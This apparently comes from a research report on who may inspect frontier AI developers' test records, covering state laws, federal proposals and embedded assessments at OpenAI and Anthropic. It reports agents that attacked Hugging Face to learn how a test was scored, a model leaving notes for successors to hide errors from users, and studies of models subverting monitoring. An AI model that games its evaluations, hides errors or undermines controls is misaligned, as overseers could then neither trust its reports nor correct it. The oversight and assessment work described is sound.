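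The office must provide a confidential channel for these summaries and limit access to staff who need them. The summaries are also exempt from the state's public-records law. But the developer writes the summary, and SB 53 gives the office no right to inspect the records behind it. In the invented case, California might receive a sentence saying that the model had stayed below the developer's limit, and would know little more than a reader of the system card.

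Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks these rules, or makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This penalty is small compared with the EU's maximum and with the revenue a large developer could lose by delaying a release.

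State officials can get information beyond the developer's summary in two ways. The Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, can seek internal documents in an investigation or a lawsuit. The law also protects employees who assess or manage risk if they report a serious danger to the Attorney General or federal authorities. Such an employee could disclose the run that scored 26, which the developer's summary would omit. Neither route replaces regular inspection, because each depends on someone already suspecting a problem.

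New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for incident reports and more detailed requirements for safety frameworks. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, to assess large developers and publish annual reports.

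New York has therefore put AI oversight in a department whose staff already examine confidential records. The department's right to examine banks comes from banking law, however, and placing the new AI office there does not extend that right to AI developers. The office could learn from the department's examiners how to plan a review, test a sample and protect a file, but it would need its own legal powers to demand evaluation records.

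Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits of frontier developers from 2028. An auditor could see more than a state office does under SB 53, but officials would learn only what the auditor passed on. California legislators have also considered two bills involving private checkers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. Neither bill, as introduced, gave state inspectors access to developers' test records.

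### Voluntary testing in Washington and London

The US federal government has more access to unreleased models than any state does, but only with developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The Next Web reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that never became public. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards so testers can see what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do.

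CAISI's tests provide better evidence than a summary, because CAISI runs them itself and holds the transcripts. But CAISI can't use them to determine whether the developer reported its internal tests accurately. The companies can withdraw at any time, and CAISI has no power to subpoena documents or block a release, so a developer that expected an awkward result could decline to submit the model. Federal law protects trade secrets that companies share with the government, but CAISI cannot use the exemption that keeps bank examination reports out of public-records requests.

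The UK's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models by agreement, with no legal power to compel access. A voluntary tester can still get unwelcome evidence into a public document, as the institute did with its finding about Mythos 5 in Anthropic's system card, but it has to keep the developer willing to submit the next model.

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. An auditor with wide access might examine raw test records, but the government would have no right to see them or to question the auditor's conclusion.

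Federal officials have one way to compel disclosure. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can order a company under investigation to produce documents and answer questions, and can ask a court to enforce the order. If it had reason to think a developer had misled customers about safety, it could demand the transcripts and logs behind the developer's safety claims. But it would be investigating possible deception, so it could not use this power to routinely inspect every new model.

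### The powers in December 2026

The last column shows whether each arrangement reaches the raw evaluation record.

| Who may ask | For what | Compulsory? | How officials keep it secret | Penalty | Raw records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, Article 91 | Documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance | Yes | Article 78: protect trade secrets, delete after use | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if necessary and the developer kept them |
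| EU AI Office, Article 92 | Access to the model, up to employee level | Yes, on two grounds | Same, and the developer may have to switch off logging | Same | Officials create their own |
| EU AI Office, Code of Practice | Model reports and incident reports | Voluntary to sign | Article 78 | None for breaking the Code alone | A few examples from each test |
| EU AI Office, Digital Omnibus | Entry to EU premises, records and staff explanations | Yes, for AI systems | Article 78 | Fines and daily penalties | Possibly, but not as a power over models |
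| California Office of Emergency Services, SB 53 | Summaries of internal-use risk and incident reports | Yes | Restricted access, exempt from public-records law | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's new office, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Yes | State public-records law exempts trade secrets | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No general right |
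| US Federal Trade Commission | Evidence of suspected deception | Yes, in an investigation | Federal confidentiality rules | Court enforcement | Yes, if relevant to the case |
| CAISI | Models before release | No | Federal trade-secret law | None | Officials create their own |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models before release | No | Terms agreed with the developer | None | Officials create their own |
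| White House accord | Internal controls, outside auditor and board committee | No | No government right to the records | None | Not for officials |

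## What new inspection powers have been proposed?

Outside the EU, officials generally have no right to read a frontier developer's raw test records. Several US proposals would have those records examined routinely, but they differ mainly on who should examine them: civil servants, an industry body under a government agency, or private firms that the developer hires and the government licenses.

### Civil servants who examine developers

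*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Wills, proposes applying bank supervision to AI almost unchanged. By law, companies could train a model using more than a set amount of computing power only if they submitted to supervision. They would then send officials regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. Officials could ask for more information, read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff at any level. At the hypothetical developer with a limit of 22 tasks, they could request the logs of every run and question the engineer who remembered the run that scored 26.

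Wills expects officials to begin by spreading good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to the model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. The essay leaves open who would pay the supervisors and what the public would learn from them.

Wills concedes that supervisors may defer too much to companies that know more and pay far better than the government. Supervisors may also use their discretion arbitrarily, leave companies unsure how to comply, or stray into matters that other regulators handle better. An office holding developers' secrets would also attract hackers. A longer paper by Wills, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore argues that governments should use supervision only where nothing else can meet the goal, where the goal matters more than the danger of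 giving officials discretion, and where supervision could actually work. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The last is the least certain, since the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had wide access and still acted too late.

A more intensive version would give each developer its own permanent team of supervisors, who would monitor it continuously instead of arriving before each release. The team could be based inside the company, like the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at US power plants, but it could also supervise closely from outside, as British bank supervisors generally do. An outside team could work remotely most of the time, reading regular reports and following data from the developer's own monitoring systems. It would go to the developer's offices to examine a model's internals, because copying the weights elsewhere would give thieves a second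 target.

Continuous attention matters because developers use their newest models internally, sometimes for months, before they sell them, and an inspector who came only at launch would miss that period. But the team, like resident bank examiners, might grow too close to the company. It would also depend on the company to select much of what it read, since it could not read everything.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

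The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. Brokers must join and fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it. Congress has used similar arrangements for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, describes an AI version of FINRA that any domestic company with a model trained using at least 10^26 computing operations would have to join. The body's examiners would audit each company's practices, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before the company could deploy them, even internally. If a developer disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to settle. The developer could appeal a formal decision to the body's board, then to the supervising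 agency, then to a federal court.

The body could order extra tests or stricter monitoring, while the agency would handle large fines and suspensions. Thomas would build that agency out of CAISI, the federal centre that now tests models by agreement. The money would come from a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. This would give any one developer less influence over the budget than direct fees would. Thomas does not specify what the body would publish about its findings.

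Thomas prefers a private body partly because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. The body's board would be harder to control, since only the board could remove its members. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three. But each new independent member would need support from most industry members, so developers acting together could block a critic they feared.

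Thomas also expects developers to want the rules enforced against their rivals. That seems likely when a rule burdens one company more than another. It is less likely for a weakness all developers share, such as poor elicitation, because a strict examiner would embarrass everyone who paid for the test.

Google published its own version in June 2026. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, which he wanted working by the end of the year. Thomas objects that these proposals set standards for models without explaining who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer contested the result. This is a large gap for evaluation records, because a standard for test scores does little if nobody can examine how the developer got them.

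The Trump administration considered a similar body. In July, *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* (Eastland and Cook) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design an independent regulator that would answer to the SEC. Developers had complained about improvised federal action, including export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it.

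It is unclear whether the plan will be adopted. At a congressional hearing in September, Bessent argued that legal liability was the best guarantee of safety and warned against letting large developers capture their regulator, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Later that month the White House signed its voluntary accord with six companies. Thomas thinks a fully binding body would need an act of Congress, although the president could sponsor a voluntary one first.

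### Private checkers under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on July 23 with co-sponsors including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would create two kinds of private checker, and a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would oversee the system.

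The first requirement applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, taken in over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years. The company would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. If the invented developer's framework set the limit at 22 tasks, the auditor would check that the company had respected that limit but would not have to assess whether the limit was sensible.

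A company with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would judge whether the framework itself was good enough and would cover the company's internal use of its models as well as public releases.

The auditor and the verifier would both have access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed. But the developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid it to take notes or make copies. Without notes, the auditor would struggle to compare 100 transcripts with their grades. The developer's restrictions on the verifier would have to be reasonable and narrow, and the verifier would have to describe any important limits in its report.

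The verifier would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. Officials could ask for the full report and its supporting materials, or order a new assessment to reproduce a finding. They could learn about the run that scored 26 if the verifier had found it. The bill gives them no general right to search the developer's logs, question its staff or test the model themselves.

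Officials' access to the annual audit is less certain because two clauses in the draft conflict. One gives them only a redacted copy on request, while the other requires the developer to send them an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

The public would see more of these reports than it sees of bank examinations. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of both kinds of report within 30 days and justify the redactions. The Under Secretary could review the redactions in a verifier's report if officials thought the developer had removed too much. The verifier's reports and supporting materials would be exempt from federal public-records requests once officials held them. The exemption does not cover the incident reports and quarterly risk summaries that developers would also submit, but the bill requires the Under Secretary to limit access to those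 to staff who need it.

Under the bill, a developer that refused a verifier access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a model, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals.

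Officials would have few tools for less urgent problems. After a critical report, the developer would have to describe what it has done or will do, and the verifier would have to give an opinion on whether that is enough. No clause clearly requires the developer to follow the verifier's recommendations. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have ways to make companies fix shortcomings earlier, as bank examiners do by issuing a "matter requiring attention."

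The verifier also works for a company that chose it and could replace it. The Under Secretary could revoke the verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, which gives the verifier a reason to be careful. But the bill would protect it from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct causing death or serious injury.

The table compares who would inspect, on what terms, and what outsiders would see.

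| Proposal | Who inspects | What they may see | What they may do | Who pays | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wills's supervision | Civil servants | Internal documents, meetings and staff | Give guidance, delay releases, require changes, revoke a licence | Left open | Left open |
| Thomas's industry body | The body's own examiners | Developer's practices, from training data to monitoring | Order extra tests or monitoring; the agency may fine or suspend | Levy on computing providers | Left open |
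| FRONTIER Act auditor | Private firm | Records, staff and systems needed to check compliance | Report departures from the framework | Developer | Summary and redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act verifier | Licensed private firm | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Recommend corrections, refer urgent dangers to the Commerce Secretary | Developer | Summary and redacted report |

A rival bill, the American AI Security Act, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on November 10. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues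 that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such a review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

### Regulating the company or the model

The trigger for supervision affects which records an inspector can demand. If a law applies to each model above a computing threshold, inspectors will naturally look to the tests of that model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company instead, based on a trigger such as its spending on AI research and development. They doubt that training compute will remain a good guide to what a model can do, and point out that many dangers come from how a company behaves, such as how it protects its secrets or uses unreleased models.

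Under a model-based law, the invented developer might argue that the run of 26 came from an earlier checkpoint and was therefore irrelevant to the released model. That argument would be much weaker if the law covered all of the company's testing. An inspector could then ask for records of abandoned models, security logs, internal safety debates and the minutes of the meeting that set the limit at 22.

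The drawback is a much wider search, which leaves more room for the scope to drift, as Wills fears. A spending threshold could also miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply. The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. It selects companies by their models' computing power and their finances, and the checkers then examine how each company manages risk overall. A company just below the $10 billion threshold would have an annual audit but no licensed verifier, however dangerous its model.

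### How far the bank comparison holds

There are so few frontier developers that a permanent inspection team for each would be affordable. But an AI inspector might have only four companies to compare, each with its own tests, so learning what is normal would be harder than it is for a bank examiner who has read loan files at 50 similar banks. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary send Congress anonymised figures on safety incidents each year, but with so few developers, informed readers could often guess which ones were involved.

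AI also lacks an agreed measure of risk, whereas a bank examiner who downgrades a loan can estimate the loss and the capital needed to cover it. Wills treats the uncertainty in AI as a reason for supervision, because fixed rules would soon be out of date and officials would learn as they went. That argument is more persuasive for gathering information than for granting wide discretion, since a developer would find it hard to appeal against a judgment that no standard governs. The FRONTIER Act's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could read the same transcripts and disagree about that, though they should find it much easier to agree on whether the model completed 20 tasks.

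Banks accept intrusive supervision partly because the government insures their deposits and can lend to them in a crisis. AI developers have no such guarantee. But governments also supervise nuclear plants and aviation, mainly to protect people who could be hurt, so such support is not the only possible justification for supervision.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court noted that it had recognised only four industries as closely regulated enough for looser rules on warrantless inspections: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running junkyards. An AI developer could argue that its industry does not belong on that list. A law that let developers challenge a demand for records before a neutral judge would be safer from a court challenge than one that copied bank examiners' powers.

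Finally, a failing bank usually loses money before it harms its depositors, and the losses appear in its accounts. A dangerous model might do harm without any such warning, and its developer could be highly profitable until then. This strengthens the case for early access but also makes it harder for an inspector to act. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors hesitated even when the losses were already in its published accounts, whereas an AI inspector might have to challenge a release based on a few alarming transcripts.

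### Opposition and prospects

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, opposes government approval of models. Eastland and Cook report that when a Chinese company released a strong new model in July, Sacks called it the result of America "tying itself in knots". His objection applies most directly to Gottheimer's review and Thomas's compulsory tests, which could delay a release. The FRONTIER Act does not require approval before release, though its audits would still take developers' time and money. Trump's June 2 order set up voluntary testing and did not authorise compulsory licensing.

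Bessent's opposition is different because he prefers liability, which relies on courts instead of inspectors. A lawsuit can force a developer to hand over test records, but usually only after somebody has been hurt. The threat of a lawsuit might make developers more careful, or it might discourage them from writing down their doubts.

Much of the industry's effort has gone into stopping state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. The figure rests on the group's assumptions about faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On November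 19, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in place, which would remove much of what the industry hoped to gain.

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*). But Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). The new version would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

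If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever passed.

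## What have outside assessors been allowed to see inside AI companies?

Congress has not decided who should inspect frontier developers, but a few outside researchers have already worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation, in what researchers call embedded assessments. In a full embedded assessment, outsiders get nearly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually at the developer's offices. The 2026 visits are the best available evidence of what a regulator might find there and what a developer withholds when nobody can compel disclosure.

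### The first visits

In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks examining some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. METR published an account of the visit, which was a pilot and covered a narrow range of Anthropic's internal activity. Tests of the finished model could hardly have found these weaknesses, because they were in the systems around the model.

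After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. They initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Without being able to query the model, they could not put an agent back in the same situation, change one detail and see whether it behaved differently. Without the infrastructure data, they were less likely to notice anything missing from the records OpenAI gave them. They also had far more material than three people could read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents.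 Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Even so, the public learned from METR's report in late August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked.

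Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, in what seems to have been a separate exercise. Each sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The two saw internal code and documents and could talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. They found several flaws and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, so readers could not tell how much was missing.

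### The promise of employee-like access

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he considered key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" there. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

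Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for giving outside evaluators embedded access. Outside testers have often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use.

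Training records can also change how a test score should be interpreted. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies whether AI systems resist being shut down, says that if a model scores well on a shutdown test, only someone with the training data and evaluation logs can establish whether the developer trained it to do well on that test. In the hypothetical case of the developer that reported 20 completed tasks, an assessor who could search the logs as an employee does might find the unreported run of 26 without having to ask for it.

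Charnock and colleagues propose that employee-like access should let evaluators see what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see, along with anything else they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. The evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable.

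Amodei committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement of this kind, but in mid-November TecnoAndroid wrote that OpenAI seemed to be the first to act on the idea, which had originated at Anthropic. METR had already spent three weeks at Anthropic in March, but that arrangement predated the pledge and ended after one project. Anthropic may have been negotiating in private, so its slower start is weak evidence about its intentions.

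### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with outside assessors, it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post, which adds, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which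 he denied. According to the researchers' open letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI replied on October 9 that an internal investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the full statement, carried in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' letter described, that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it had never fired anyone for raising them. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not give more specific reasons.

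Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to assessors. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong, if anything, can't know what is safe to tell METR. OpenAI says, however, that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety groups.

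### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of these agreements differ considerably. Depending on the project, assessors may see checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to the staff responsible, according to the announcement as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

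| Assessor | What it will study | What it may see | Main limit | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records | Only agreed claims, models and periods | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A sample of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One training run | Findings, after redaction |
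| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests | A report on released models only, after redaction |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Some findings as the work goes on |

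Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, so METR could use a record of one large run to see when a bad behaviour appeared and what rewarded it. METR may set its own priorities within that run. But OpenAI chose a narrower scope than METR had proposed in October, when METR said that evaluators should ideally have the same access as an employee to the company's code and infrastructure. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another review of OpenAI's monitoring.

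Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the pilot's terms unusually openly. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, are due to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. Transluce will take no payment, but OpenAI will cover computing costs. OpenAI must approve each team member. Transluce will see the raw reasoning of several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about internal-only models. This leaves a serious gap in what the public will learn, because internal models were behind the Hugging Face attack.

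However, Transluce will disclose what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That could help a regulator decide which records to demand by law. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has a different role. Its researchers will monitor training, help with debugging and report mainly to OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders weaker evidence than an assessment written for them would.

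### The terms of the Apollo assessment

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed public terms. Six Apollo staff will work inside the company for four months. If they all work full-time, that is about 500 person-days, compared with about 15 for METR's visit to Anthropic and at most 18 for the Hugging Face investigation.

The subject is subversion, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of its successors. There is already some evidence of related behaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's published finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users.

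Apollo will test four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from the announcement:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

One report will cover the training claim and another will cover the rest. To check these claims, Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, along with records of reinforcement learning runs that include the model's reasoning and rewards where available. It will also be able to question checkpoints from the middle of training.

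A single clear counterexample would refute any of the first three claims, but a search that finds none can't fully confirm them. Suppose a model attempted subversion in one of every 100,000 internal sessions. Assessors would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen sessions to have a 95% chance of including at least one attempt, and then they would have to recognise it. The strength of the evidence for the third claim also depends on the fourth, because finding no attempts in the logs is much less reassuring if models can subvert controls without revealing it in their reasoning.

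OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. It may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence from the reports. Apollo can say how the redactions affect its conclusions and how much they limit readers' ability to judge them. This is an improvement on the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, but knowing that evidence is missing doesn't let anyone check the finding.

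The strictest rules cover conversations with employees. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak with, although Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose the hypothetical developer used the same rule, and an engineer told an assessor about the run that scored 26. The assessor could publish that only if the developer confirmed it or the assessor found the log. If the developer declined to confirm it, the assessor could say that the developer had declined an attestation and explain how this limited the conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer had said.

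The rule protects the company from rumours and honest mistakes, such as an engineer misremembering a score. It does little damage when the assessor can get the relevant log. It matters more for facts that staff know but never wrote down, such as why a team abandoned a test halfway through.

### Critics of the November terms

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages might show what staff thought of a result before anyone wrote the official account. Von Arx told NPR that interviews help assessors find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI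 wanted to abandon quietly.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an independent investigation would not give the company the final say over much of what investigators examine. Mowshowitz is more positive about the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. But he concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, and points out that OpenAI's announcement cites its weaker promises under the White House accord without mentioning that pledge.

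OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to employees it has not approved, and can use a formal process to obtain statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said assessors are getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question.

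So far, the critics are right about the pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. But a narrow project can still answer a specific question well. Apollo, for example, may not need access to every Slack channel to find a training task that rewarded bad behaviour.

Companies also legitimately worry that evaluators could take their secrets to rivals. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising their work, limiting what they take off site and making them wait before they join a competitor. OpenAI took similar precautions by approving team members and keeping devices in its building. The proposals offer less support for letting the company choose which employees an assessor may interview. An interview might reveal secrets unrelated to the project, but a confidentiality agreement could cover those.

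### What a regulator would have in addition

These assessors can all ask for more information, but the company can refuse. A regulator with compulsory powers could have demanded the infrastructure data that METR and Redwood lacked, and enforced the demand through a court or a fine. The regulator could also choose which training run to examine. California may soon get some records through the courts. According to ITPro, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

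A regulator could also offer legal protection to employees who talk. Section 1831j of title 12 of the U.S. Code bars an insured bank from firing an employee for telling a federal banking agency about a possible violation of the law. The employee can sue, and a court can order the bank to give the job back. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but that protection would be much harder to apply to routine conversations with a nonprofit such as METR. Under a protection like the banking one, a developer could still fire someone who had leaked secrets, but a judge could examine the evidence, which nobody outside OpenAI can do in the dispute over the three researchers.

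The assessors also have no power to make a company fix what they find. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws found in the summer monitoring review that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Bank examiners must verify such fixes. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can go to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but the published terms provide no further appeal. Charnock and colleagues recommend that serious concerns go to a government body if the company's own oversight fails to resolve them.

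That would help only if the government body had to respond. US law limits bank supervisors' discretion when a bank's capital falls too low. At the lowest capital level, regulators generally have 90 days to put the bank into receivership or justify another course. The rule did not help at Silicon Valley Bank, whose reported capital stayed above the trigger until the bank run. An AI law could set triggers that don't depend on the developer's own figures, such as the developer refusing to hand over logs or an inspector finding an unreported run above the developer's limit.

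## What does each level of access let an inspector find?

OpenAI's November agreements give some assessors access to old transcripts and others access to the internals of models in training. Researchers usually describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box, depending on how much of the model's inner workings an inspector can see and change.

### What an inspector can type, read and change

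Suppose an inspector wants to check the hypothetical developer's report that its model completed 20 of 100 laboratory-planning tasks. With black-box access, the inspector types a task and reads the answer. In their January 2026 paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues also count some valuable extras as black-box:

- the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering
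- checkpoints from different points in training
- a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests
- a switch for the filters that screen prompts and answers

Testing the helpful-only version with the filters off helps show whether a failure comes from a lack of ability or from a safeguard. An inspector with these extras can rerun the 100 tasks, try to get past the safeguards, and see how the model performs on unfamiliar material. But an inspector can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and the score depends heavily on their skill at prompting. Black-box methods are also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

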